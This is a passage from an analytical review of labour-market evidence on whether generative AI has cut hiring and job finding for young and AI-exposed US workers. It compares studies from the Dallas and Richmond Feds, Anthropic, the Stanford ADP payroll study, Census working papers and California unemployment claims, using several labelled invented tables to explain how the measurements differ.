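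The split by adoption gives better evidence of an AI effect. Among workers with similar exposure, job finding has fallen more for those in industries that advertise for AI skills, as one would expect if AI were replacing work. But industries that adopt AI differ in other ways. Ahn and Carollo's high-exposure, high-adoption group consists largely of software, law, consulting, finance and university jobs, and 75% of its employed workers have degrees, so a downturn in professional services would also lower job finding in this group.

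Any test also needs a baseline for what an ordinary slowdown would have done, and the two research teams use different ones. Ahn and Carollo argue that unemployment normally swings more in less exposed occupations, so a larger rise in exposed ones must have some other cause. Borovičková and Macaluso observe that job finding normally falls most for primary workers, who are the typical workers in many exposed jobs. By that standard, an ordinary slowdown would explain part of a larger fall among them.

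Past recessions are a poor guide because they involved mass layoffs, which fall heavily on less exposed work such as construction and restaurants. No earlier period of low hiring and low firing, without AI, is available for comparing how programmers and cooks fare. Ahn and Carollo tried to remove the effect of the business cycle by including labor market tightness in each person's occupation in their regression, but tightness had no detectable relationship with job finding, so the control removes very little.

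The job-finding rate of exposed workers in high-adoption industries recovered in early 2026, even though AI systems were more capable than a year earlier and more firms were using them. A temporary pause in hiring, whether caused by uncertainty about AI or by the economy, fits this better than steady replacement of workers does.

### Job finding by age and education

Young people are scarce in the groups with the largest declines. Over 2012–2026, people aged 24 or under made up 15% of the unemployed in Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group, compared with 32% in the least exposed. In a typical month, the whole CPS sample includes about ten unemployed young people from the most exposed occupations. Estimating their job-finding rate requires pooling several years of data or using a much lower threshold for "exposed".

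Kaymak finds that the extra rise in unemployment in exposed occupations was larger among young workers. This is the closest evidence on early-career job seekers, but it probably misses graduates who have not yet worked in the occupation they want.

Ahn and Carollo see a problem that extends beyond the youngest workers. The share of permanent job losers who came from high-exposure, high-adoption work rose by 7.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025–26, and the increase was larger among graduates aged 55 to 64. Among new entrants aged 20 to 24, the mix of exposure groups barely changed. Among new entrants aged 25 to 54 with some education beyond high school, the share in the two high-exposure groups rose from 34% to 67%.

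That jump is hard to interpret because most new entrants with a score got it from a job they found later. A larger share in exposed occupations could mean that more entrants were getting exposed jobs. Ahn and Carollo say their conclusion largely holds when they include imputed scores for entrants without one.

Borovičková and Macaluso find that new entrants' job-finding rate has fallen only modestly in recent years compared with the rates of people who lost or quit a job, so they set entrants aside. But new entrants are a poor proxy for graduates. Recent graduates may also be assigned the wrong attachment type, because someone who spent last year studying has a record like a weakly attached worker's. The briefs contain little about that group.

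In Ahn and Carollo's regression, which covers unemployed people of all ages since 2023, college graduates were no more likely to find work in a given month than people who had not finished high school, after controlling for age, sex, labor market tightness and AI scores. The estimated difference is 0.05 percentage points, with a standard error of about one point. Graduates have lower unemployment because they keep their jobs, which does not help a 22-year-old without one.

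Comparisons of young people with and without degrees mostly use unemployment rates. Ozkan told the St. Louis Fed that the gap between the two groups of young men had stayed close to zero since mid-2023, although he would have expected it to widen as overall unemployment rose. He attributes this partly to AI and partly to the strong recovery after the pandemic, which helped people without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute, however, argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause of rising unemployment, because the rate has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less exposed. A general slowdown could raise both rates while AI raised one of them further, so this argument rules out AI only as the main explanation.

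William Rodgers III and Alice Kassens, also of the St. Louis Fed, compared April 2023 with December 2025. According to Higher Ed Dive, the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points, mainly because more were unemployed rather than because they stopped looking. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* reports that among young people entering the labour market with no more than a high school diploma, the employment rate rose by 0.8 points and the unemployment rate by only 0.2. Slower hiring has evidently not hurt all young people equally, but changes in employment and unemployment rates do not show how quickly anyone found work.

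Fairlie and Wu tested directly whether the change in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 varied with an occupation's exposure to AI and with how easily people can do its work from home. They report a relationship only with remote work, and the evidence for it is limited.

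## Getting a first job without being counted as unemployed

Most people who enter the US labour force go straight into a job (74% did in October 2026), but job-finding rates leave them out. If fewer students go straight from study into work, fewer young people will have jobs, yet the unemployment rate may hardly change. Two studies from early 2026 found signs of such a decline in occupations exposed to AI. Both used small samples, and an analysis of newer data could neither confirm the decline nor rule it out.

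### From study to work between two interviews

If a student takes her last exam after the May interview and starts a job before the June one, the survey never counts her as unemployed, even if she applied for jobs all year. Graduates who appear to enter work directly may therefore have searched for a long time.

Direct entry is common in weak labour markets too. Between January and February 2012, when the unemployment rate was 8.3%, 3.5 million people entered work from outside the labour force and 2.4 million from unemployment, according to the Arrowhead Center (2012) at New Mexico State University. But 3.5 million people also left both work and the labour force that month. Much of this movement has nothing to do with first jobs, since it includes people who work on and off and some whose status the survey recorded wrongly.

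When a student does not get a job she would once have gotten, the effect on the unemployment rate depends on what she does instead. The table shows this for a hypothetical age group of 10,000 people, in which 100 students do not get such jobs.

| What the 100 students do | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labour force | Unemployment rate | Share of the age group in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
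| Start the jobs, as before | 7,200 | 600 | 2,200 | 7.7% | 72% |
| Look for other work | 7,100 | 700 | 2,200 | 9.0% | 71% |
| Stay in education | 7,100 | 600 | 2,300 | 7.8% | 71% |
| Work in cafés | 7,200 | 600 | 2,200 | 7.7% | 72% |

Students who stay in education lower the employment rate but barely change the unemployment rate. Those who work in cafés instead of starting the careers they trained for affect neither rate.

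The share of 22- to 25-year-olds in work has barely fallen. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) puts it at 72.3% for January to October 2022 and 72.0% for July 2025 to September 2026. If entry to exposed jobs fell sharply, then most of the people affected must have found other work, or employment among other young people must have risen enough to offset the loss. St. Louis Fed economists found a drop of more than two percentage points, but they studied 18- to 24-year-olds and measured from April 2023, when hiring was still strong.

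### The Dallas Fed's study of entrants

Atkinson and Yamco checked whether public data supported a Stanford study of payroll records, which had found a 13% fall in employment since 2022 among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The latest version of that study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), estimates that these workers' employment is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. The CPS is much smaller than the payroll data, but it records what people were doing before they took a job and what they did afterwards.

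The Dallas study compares people aged 20 to 24 with people aged 25 to 55. It uses the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues to sort occupations into three groups, each with about a third of all employment in 2024, and keeps each occupation in the same group throughout. Because the samples are small, Atkinson and Yamco average every series over twelve months. The most common occupations in the most exposed third are retail supervisors, secretaries and customer service representatives. The results therefore cover office and service work in general, and the age range includes many people who never went to university or have not finished.

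The third of jobs most exposed to AI accounted for 16.4% of young workers' employment in November 2022 and 15.5% in September 2025, a relative fall of about 5%. Atkinson and Yamco then examined which flow of workers into or out of these jobs explained the fall.

Layoffs did not explain it, since young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. The study found no pattern by exposure among older workers either. Job finding among the unemployed did not explain it, because it fell in all six combinations of age and exposure. Before that fall, the rate had risen strongly in 2022 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, except for young people in the most exposed jobs.

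The difference appeared among people who had just entered the labour force. For each group of occupations, the study calculates

entrants' rate = people who enter the labour force straight into a job in that group / everyone who enters the labour force, with or without a job.

For young people, the rate held steady only in the least exposed jobs, and it fell by more than three percentage points in the most exposed jobs from its peak in November 2023.

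Measuring from a peak tends to exaggerate a fall, and Atkinson and Yamco give no margin of error. The date of the peak also makes it harder to attribute the fall to ChatGPT alone. If the November 2023 figure is an average of the preceding twelve months, starting in December 2022, then young people's entry into exposed jobs was at its recent high during ChatGPT's first full year. However, employers may have needed more time to change their hiring.

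Atkinson and Yamco say that the pattern does not look like a typical business cycle. Meng and Chen are less sure, because employer records show similar relative falls in young people's employment in exposed industries after the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Their comparison covers employment, so it does not show whether direct entry fell in those years. The Dallas article also warns that something else linked to exposure, such as education, could be the cause.

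The study's figure of 0.1 points for the possible effect on total unemployment follows from the size of the group. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, and 9% of 0.9 points is about 0.08 points. This assumes that each lost job added one unemployed person. If some of the young people stayed in education or took other work, the effect is smaller.

### Anthropic's count of job starts

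The second study, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), comes from Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in the subject, though it is hard to say which result would suit it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while its economists have found little effect on unemployment. Others can repeat the work because the employment data come from the CPS and the exposure scores are public.

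Massenkoff and McCrory count people aged 22 to 25 who report a job they did not have a month earlier, and sort them by the occupation they start in. They compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, the measure based on how people use Claude, to the 30% whose occupations have no exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards. Both groups' start rates swung widely in 2020 and 2021. From 2024, starts in unexposed jobs stayed at about 2% of young people a month, while starts in the most exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point.

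Since ChatGPT's release, starts in exposed jobs have averaged 14% below their 2022 level, relative to starts in unexposed jobs. That average includes 2023, when there was little or no gap. If the gap opened in January 2024 and stayed constant through the end of 2025, the 14% average implies a fall of about 22% in those two years.

Anthropic describes the 14% fall as "just barely statistically significant". At the usual 5% level, the margin of error is therefore almost as large as the estimate, so the true fall could be anywhere from near zero to near 28%. Massenkoff and McCrory also looked for higher unemployment in exposed jobs using different cut-offs for exposure, among young workers alone, and in claims for unemployment insurance, and found no clear effect in any of these tests. The more tests researchers run, the more likely it is that at least one result will be significant by chance.

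Workers over 25 showed no such fall in job starts, which is evidence against explanations that would affect all ages alike, such as a general slump in the industries that employ programmers and analysts. It is weaker evidence against a hiring freeze, because young people depend on new hiring more than older workers do.

According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts three days after publication because the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were swapped. Anthropic's page still gives the 14% figure. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory repeated the unemployment test with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative rise in unemployment for exposed workers. McCrory also wrote that hiring of young people into highly exposed jobs had softened over the past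 year, but Lichtenberg's article has no new estimate of job starts.

Anthropic's measure includes more than direct entry. If a student works in a café and joins an accounting firm after graduating, the survey counts her as employed before and after. She is therefore neither an unemployed job finder nor, in the Dallas study, an entrant, but Anthropic counts her new job as a start. Many young people enter exposed occupations from other jobs. Meng and Chen estimate that in a typical month of 2022, 2.65% of 22- to 25-year-olds without a job moved into the most exposed fifth of occupations, as did 1.59% of those working in less exposed occupations. Out of 1,000 people this age, about 280 have no job and perhaps 580 work in less exposed occupations, so about seven a month enter from the first group and nine from the second.

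If job changers are included, job starts can fall because young people stay with their employer. Ahn and Carollo found that workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to change employer. Massenkoff and McCrory also warn that surveys may measure job changes less reliably than unemployment.

### What the rates divide by

The rate at which entrants take exposed jobs can also fall because fewer entrants want those jobs, or because more people enter the labour force to do something else. In the invented figures below, 1,000 people out of an age group of 10,000 enter the labour force in a month, except in the last row, where another 176 enter because shops and restaurants are hiring.

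| Case | Want an exposed job | Start in an exposed job | Start in another job | Start out unemployed | Exposed starts as a share of entrants | Exposed starts as a share of the age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 200 | 550 | 250 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Employers cut exposed hiring | 400 | 170 | 550 | 280 | 17% | 1.7% |
| Fewer people want exposed jobs | 340 | 170 | 605 | 225 | 17% | 1.7% |
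| Other employers hire more | 400 | 200 | 726 | 250 | 17% | 2.0% |

The entrants' rate drops by three points in every case, about as much as in the Dallas study. Applicants for exposed jobs have a worse chance only when employers cut exposed hiring, with 170 in 400 getting one instead of 200. In the other two cases, half still get one.

Dividing by the whole age group, as Anthropic does, avoids one of these errors, because extra hiring in shops and restaurants leaves its rate at 2.0%. But Anthropic's rate still falls if young people lose interest in exposed jobs. It also falls if they stay at university, because students who never enter the labour force are counted in Anthropic's denominator but not in the Dallas one.

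The other columns help to choose between the explanations. Every entrant starts either in one of the three groups of jobs or unemployed, so the Dallas rates and the share who start out unemployed must add up to 100%. Atkinson and Yamco found that young people's rate held steady for the least exposed jobs and fell for the other two groups, so the share starting out unemployed must have risen. If young people had turned to other work, the rate for the least exposed jobs should have risen. The Dallas results therefore look more like a cut in hiring than a change in taste. They do not show that AI caused the cut, since slower office hiring for any reason would produce the same figures, as would students starting their search earlier because they expected it to be hard.

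This check is less conclusive for Anthropic's study. Young people's starts in unexposed jobs were flat, so they do not seem to have moved into cooking or bar work. But nearly half of all workers are in occupations between the exposed and unexposed groups, which the comparison leaves out.

Shares of employment can mislead in the same way as shares of entrants. In Meng and Chen's CPS figures, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was almost the same in July 2025 to September 2026 as in 2022, while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%. That growth would by itself lower the exposed share in the Dallas study from its starting point of 16.4% to about 15.3%, without any fall in the number of exposed jobs. Young people may still have missed out on growth in exposed occupations, where employment of 30- to 49-year-olds rose by about 9% over the same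 period.

### A later test with matched records

Meng and Chen also used matched CPS records up to September 2026 to measure how often people aged 22 to 25 without a job, whether unemployed or outside the labour force, started work in the most exposed fifth of occupations a month later. Relative to the rate for 30- to 49-year-olds, this rate was 1% higher than in 2022.

The 95% interval runs from a fall of 28% to a rise of 31%, so the estimate is compatible with both Anthropic's 14% fall and no change. The interval is wide because, by a rough count, the sample includes few people who start exposed jobs each month. About 17 million Americans are aged 22 to 25, and 28% of them, or 4.8 million, have no job. If 2.65% of those enter an exposed job each month, that is about 126,000 people. With one respondent for every 3,500 people, the sample includes about 36 of them, and only about 27 are due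 for interview in both months.

Employment levels offer another check, because young people leave exposed jobs so quickly that a lasting cut in hiring soon lowers employment. Meng and Chen estimate that about 11% of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had left them a month later. If entry had fallen by 14% in January 2024 and exits had not changed, employment would have been about 9% lower on average between April 2024 and June 2025, and about 13% lower after that. Using Anthropic's exposure scores, Meng and Chen find relative falls of only about 3% in the earlier period and 7% in the later one. The margins of error are wide enough to include the larger figures, and mistakes in recording occupations make turnover look faster than it is. Still, the employment figures suggest the fall in hiring was smaller than 14%, or came later than 2024.

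None of this shows where the missing entrants went. A study that followed people after they left university and recorded who enrolled again could distinguish a lack of job offers from a decision to keep studying. Meng and Chen lacked consistent enrolment data for the whole age range.

### Why the Richmond Fed found so little

Borovičková and Macaluso at the Richmond Fed measured something different from the Dallas Fed, and their findings seem to conflict with the Dallas findings. They found only a modest fall in job finding among new entrants and set the group aside.

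| | Dallas Fed | Richmond Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 20–24 | All |
| Who is in the denominator | Everyone entering the labour force that month | New entrants already counted as unemployed |
| Direct entry | Included | Left out |
| Exposure measure | Scores of Eloundou and colleagues | Webb's patent measure |
| Occupation used | The job the person finds | The current or most recent job |

The Richmond Fed's rule gives no exposure score to people who have never worked, so its result for new entrants combines exposed and unexposed jobs. If entry had declined only for exposed jobs, the average for all new entrants would drop slightly. The Richmond brief also describes entrants as including people who return to the labour force after at least five years without searching for work, whose job prospects may be very different from a 22-year-old's.

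A fall in direct entry can even raise the Richmond Fed's job-finding rate for unemployed entrants. Suppose that 1,000 young people enter the labour force in a month. At first, 750 go straight into jobs and 250 become unemployed, and 20% of the unemployed, or 50, find work by the next month. Then hiring weakens, and only 700 go straight into jobs. Of the original 250 unemployed, 18%, or 45, now find work. The other 50 would have gone straight into jobs before hiring weakened, and 40% of them, or 20, find work. The rate rises to 65 out of 300, or 21.7%, even though both groups have worse job prospects than before.

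Borovičková and Macaluso wanted to explain why unemployment had risen, so they could reasonably leave out people who never became unemployed. Their final brief divides the slowdown in exits from unemployment among five groups of workers, and none of those groups includes a student who stays at university because she got no job offer.

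## Hiring and separations in employer records

Household surveys reach people without a job but include few workers in any one occupation. Employers' payroll and tax records cover millions of workers and show when each one started and left. Since late 2022, fewer young people have started jobs in occupations and industries exposed to AI, and the best payroll data show no rise in departures. These records don't cover applicants whom employers turned down.

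### Hiring rates and job-finding rates

A job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who find work in a given period, so it measures a job seeker's chances. A hiring rate divides hires by employment, so it measures how much of the workforce is new, including people who moved from another employer. The invented figures below, for one month, show how the two rates can differ.

| Case | Employed | Unemployed | Hired from unemployment | Hired from outside the labour force | Hired from another employer | Hiring rate | Job-finding rate |
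|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 4.0% | 30% |
| Fewer workers change employer | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 3.0% | 30% |
| More people look for work | 1,000 | 75 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 4.0% | 20% |

In the second row, the hiring rate falls by a quarter, although unemployed people find work as easily as before. In the third row, 50% more people compete for the same 15 jobs, and the hiring rate stays at 4.0%. It would also stay at 4.0% if every job seeker sent ten times as many applications.

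The hiring rate includes students who go straight into work and people who change jobs, both of whom the job-finding rate leaves out, which is an advantage when studying graduates. It also classifies each hire by the new job rather than the previous one.

### Where the 19% comes from

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026) is the Stanford payroll study that Atkinson and Yamco checked against public data. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at US firms. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The CPS, by comparison, includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a given month.

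The study sorts occupations into five groups using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same pace as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

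The shortfall is much larger than the fall in total employment. The two most exposed groups held about 57% of the age group's jobs in November 2022, or 570 of every 1,000. By June 2026 they had lost about 63 of those jobs while the other groups had gained about 43, so total employment fell by only 20, or 2%. If a young person becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, the move adds to the shortfall twice, because it lowers one count and raises the other. If 60 of the 1,000 had switched from exposed to other jobs and nobody had lost work, the shortfall would be about 21%.

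The youngest group's 2% fall is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older group, by as much as 11% among 35- to 40-year-olds. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of widespread job loss from AI.

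The first version of the study reported a 13% fall, but it used a regression that removed firm-wide shocks. The shortfall in the data to July 2025 was 15% when calculated the same way as the 19%. The shortfall has therefore widened by four percentage points in eleven months, not six.

The study also separates occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they use it as an assistant. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points more slowly where handing over whole tasks was one standard deviation more common. The relationship weakens steadily with age. Use as an assistant had no clear relationship with young people's employment and a small positive one for workers in their forties. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior work, but the tasks people hand over completely are probably the most routine ones, and employers may have been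 cutting routine office jobs for other reasons.

Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West and 7% in the South. It fell furthest in the states with the highest use of Claude relative to their labour force. Those states may differ in other ways, such as their share of the technology industry, although the national result holds when the study leaves out technology firms or computer occupations.

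### Fewer hires and fewer departures

Employment can shrink because fewer people join or more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker is on a firm's payroll in one month but was not the month before, and a separation when a worker was on the payroll the month before but no longer is. They add up twelve months of each and divide each total by the group's headcount at the start of the period.

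These definitions are broad. Someone who moves between two firms in the sample counts as one separation and one hire. The main sample excludes part-time staff, so a student who works part-time for a company and becomes full-time there after graduating probably counts as a hire too.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen across age groups and levels of AI exposure. Young workers' separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI, the rate in the most exposed occupations should have fallen less, or risen. Hiring of young workers, however, weakened in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones.

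This is good evidence that the decline came through hiring, but it does not rule out extra layoffs. Separations include people who quit, so a fall in quitting can hide a rise in layoffs. Suppose 240 of 1,000 workers quit in a year and employers lay off 60. If quits fall to 180 and layoffs rise by a third to 80, total separations still fall from 300 to 260.

Hires and separations also affect each other, as the study acknowledges. An employer that loses fewer people has fewer jobs to refill, so part of the fall in hiring reflects the fall in quitting and would not change employment. But employment of young people in exposed jobs fell, so hiring dropped by more than departures did.

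Starting pay could have shown whether employers wanted fewer graduates or graduates were avoiding jobs exposed to AI, because a shortage of applicants should raise pay and a shortage of vacancies should lower it. Among young new hires, real starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure. However, the data cover only base salaries, which employers are slow to change, and not bonuses or shares, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

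### How well the ADP sample represents the country

The ADP study keeps only firms that were in the data throughout, because ADP gains and loses clients and a departing client would otherwise look like a mass layoff. Surviving firms tend to do better than average. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, while total US payroll employment grew by 3.1%. If firms can enter and leave the sample, its total employment falls by 3.7%, but the pattern by age and AI exposure is similar.

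The sample also overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and exposed occupations relative to the national economy. It includes very few firms with fewer than ten employees and none founded since 2021. If graduates whom large firms no longer hire are joining new or small firms, the study would record the drop in hiring at large firms but not the increase elsewhere.

About 30% of records also lack a job title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill these gaps with the worker's most recent earlier occupation or, if there is none, the next one that appears. They conclude that their findings do not depend on this choice, because young people's employment falls in the most exposed jobs and grows in the least exposed ones whichever method they use. But the size of the fall does vary, with employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations down 8% when the gaps are left unfilled,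 7% when only earlier occupations are used, and 12% when both earlier and later ones are used.

The extra fall probably comes partly from filling in missing job titles from later records. A worker with no title in November 2022 has more than three years of later records that could supply one, while a worker with no title in June 2026 has none. This adds people to the starting count but not to the final one. The same bias should affect less exposed jobs, so it distorts the level of employment more than the gap between groups.

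The most serious challenge to the ADP result comes from the American Community Survey (ACS). Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample grew 13.2 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the ACS, the difference was 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. Restricting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, to match ADP, reduces the difference to 1.9 points. The table breaks down this restricted comparison by sector.

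| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 22% | 34% | −21.3 points | −23.1 points |
| Goods-producing | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |
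| All sectors | | | −1.9 | −13.2 |

ADP and the ACS agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where many graduates look for their first job. ADP's heavier weighting towards those sectors explains little of the overall difference. By a rough calculation, reweighting ADP's sector gaps by the ACS's sector shares would narrow its total gap only from about 13 points to 11. About two-thirds of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones.

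Some of the difference between the ACS and ADP results may be an error in the ACS. The Census Bureau revised its method of estimating immigration for the 2024 survey, which changed how many people each respondent represents. In education, health and public administration, the number of young workers in the least exposed jobs fell by 12% using the published weights, but the number of respondents in those jobs rose by 5%. Counting respondents without weights widens the overall ACS gap from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which is still only about a third of ADP's, and unweighted counts are not estimates of the population.

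The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country. The evidence for a decline is much stronger in white-collar industries, where a payroll sample and a national survey show almost the same gap.

### Hires by industry and state

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which cover nearly all private employers, including the small and new firms that the ADP study misses. The QWI report hires, separations and employment by age group, and Tucker studies people aged 22 to 24. Tucker divides the data into cells, each covering one industry in one state, such as insurance in Ohio, and compares the fifth of cells with the highest AI exposure to the rest.

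Hiring of young people in the most exposed cells fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in those cells fell by 12% after regression adjustments, mainly because of the drop in hiring, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The same relationship appears in most sectors, although a few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth. Young workers' earnings grew only slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

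By early 2025 the hiring rate in the exposed cells had largely recovered. Tucker attributes the recovery to the smaller number of young employees. The invented example below shows how. A fifth of a group of 1,000 workers leaves every quarter, and 200 hires replace them. Employers then cut hires by 12%, to 176 a quarter, and never restore them.

| Quarter | Hires | Employment at the start of the quarter | Hiring rate |
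|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| 1st after the cut | 176 | 1,000 | 17.6% |
| 5th | 176 | 929 | 18.9% |
| 11th | 176 | 893 | 19.7% |

After ten quarters the hiring rate is almost back to normal, but employment has fallen by 11% and graduates are still competing for 12% fewer openings. For someone looking for a first job, the number of hires is more useful than the hiring rate.

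Tucker also splits hires into backfill hires, which replace people who have left, and job gains, which come from expanding employers. Both dropped suddenly for young workers when ChatGPT appeared, compared with older workers in the same industries. Fewer people quitting would reduce backfill hires but would not explain why expanding firms hired fewer young people.

Interest rates were rising at the same time, and Tucker estimates their effect from how industries responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Highly exposed industries were no more sensitive to these changes than others on average. Even so, interest rate shocks up to 2023 may explain up to about three points of the 12-point relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. They do not appear to explain how fast hires dropped.

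AI does not easily explain that speed either, because few employers could have reorganised junior work around a chatbot within months. Some of Tucker's estimates also show earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic.

### What is lost without occupations

The QWI record workers' industries but not their occupations. A receptionist at a software company works in a highly exposed industry, while a programmer at a hospital works in a less exposed one. Any industry's exposure score therefore has to average over very different jobs.

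Suppose an industry hires 1,000 young people a quarter, 400 of them into exposed occupations. If employers cut those 400 hires by 30% and change nothing else, total hires fall by 120, or 12%. Total hires also fall by 12% if the industry is doing badly and employers cut every kind of hire by that much. The first case suggests an effect of AI and the second an ordinary slump, but they look the same in industry data. ADP's job titles make it possible to distinguish them. The two sources are more useful together because Tucker covers almost every private employer but not occupations, while the ADP study covers occupations at a selected group of firms.

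Industry data can also hide an effect. If a hospital stops hiring junior programmers but takes on more nurses, its total hires may not change. The 12% fall could therefore be too large or too small an estimate of what happened to exposed jobs.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI, which avoids the need to know their occupation. For new graduates with the most exposed majors, the share employed shortly after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

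Unlike any hiring rate, this approach includes graduates who found no job. It also helps explain why pay looks stable in the ADP data. If a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop, average pay falls among computer science graduates but not among young programmers. The fall in employment need not conflict with Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant rise in graduate unemployment, because the unemployment rate leaves out graduates who return to university.

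### Why a hiring cut shrinks the youngest group most

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, argue that a general fall in hiring would produce the age pattern in the ADP data even if AI replaced no junior staff. Google sells AI, so they have an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the argument with arithmetic. In *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), they imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers stop hiring for a year and lay off nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by 25%. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues move up into it.

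A smaller cut in hiring has a similar but smaller effect. In a group of 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, 250 might age out and 300 might leave their employers in a year, so employers must hire 550 people to keep the number constant. An older group of the same size gains about as many people through ageing as it loses, and its members change jobs less often, so it may need only 200 hires. The table shows the effect of a 10% cut in hires over one year.

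| Group of 1,000 workers | Age in | Age out | Leave | Hires needed | Change after a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, exposed jobs | 0 | 250 | 300 | 550 | −5.5% |
| Aged 40–49, exposed jobs | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | −2.0% |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | −3.5% |

The same percentage cut in hiring shrinks the youngest group by nearly three times as much as the older one. Actual hiring figures fit this reasonably well. In LinkedIn data from July 2025, quoted by Iscenko and Curto Millet, the entry-level hiring rate was 23% below its pre-pandemic level and the overall rate was 18% below. Applying those cuts to the first two rows for a year would shrink the young group by about 13% and the older one by about 4%. Iscenko and Curto Millet also find that online advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel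 since spring 2022.

The third row affects the comparison between exposed and less exposed jobs. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so few people hold them before the age of 22. Shops and warehouses employ many 18- to 21-year-olds, who move into the 22–25 group as they get older. An equal cut in hiring would therefore reduce the number of 22- to 25-year-olds more in exposed jobs, even if AI did not cause the cut.

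An equal fall in hiring in both kinds of job cannot account for a 19% shortfall on its own. Using the numbers in the table, hires in both would have to fall by about 40% and stay at that level for years. Employment of young people in less exposed jobs would then have fallen by about a quarter, but in the ADP sample it grew by 10%. Hiring must therefore have fallen further in exposed jobs than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet accept this, but attribute it to rising interest rates.

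Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that neither the rate at which workers age out of the group nor movement between more and less exposed occupations changed meaningfully over the period. This answers only part of the objection, because in the table 250 people age out every year whether or not employers cut hiring, and the youngest group still shrinks most.

Their other evidence is more persuasive. Employment also diverges by exposure in jobs that do not require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the sample for that age group is small and volatile. In both groups, exposed and less exposed jobs rely on new hiring to a more similar extent, so ageing alone should produce a smaller gap. Ageing therefore explains a good deal of the difference between young and older workers in exposed occupations, but much less of the difference between young people in exposed and less exposed ones.

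### Layoffs in California's unemployment claims

Unemployment insurance claims provide a separate check on layoffs. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts the state's new claims up to May 2026 by AI exposure. Claimants choose their previous occupation from a list, and the researchers assign it an exposure score. Occupations that score in the top quarter count as highly exposed.

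Statewide unemployment claims from occupations highly exposed to AI have not surged since ChatGPT's release. These occupations made up 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase. Claims from exposed workers did jump after the large layoff announcements most plausibly linked to AI, which shows that the method can detect layoffs.

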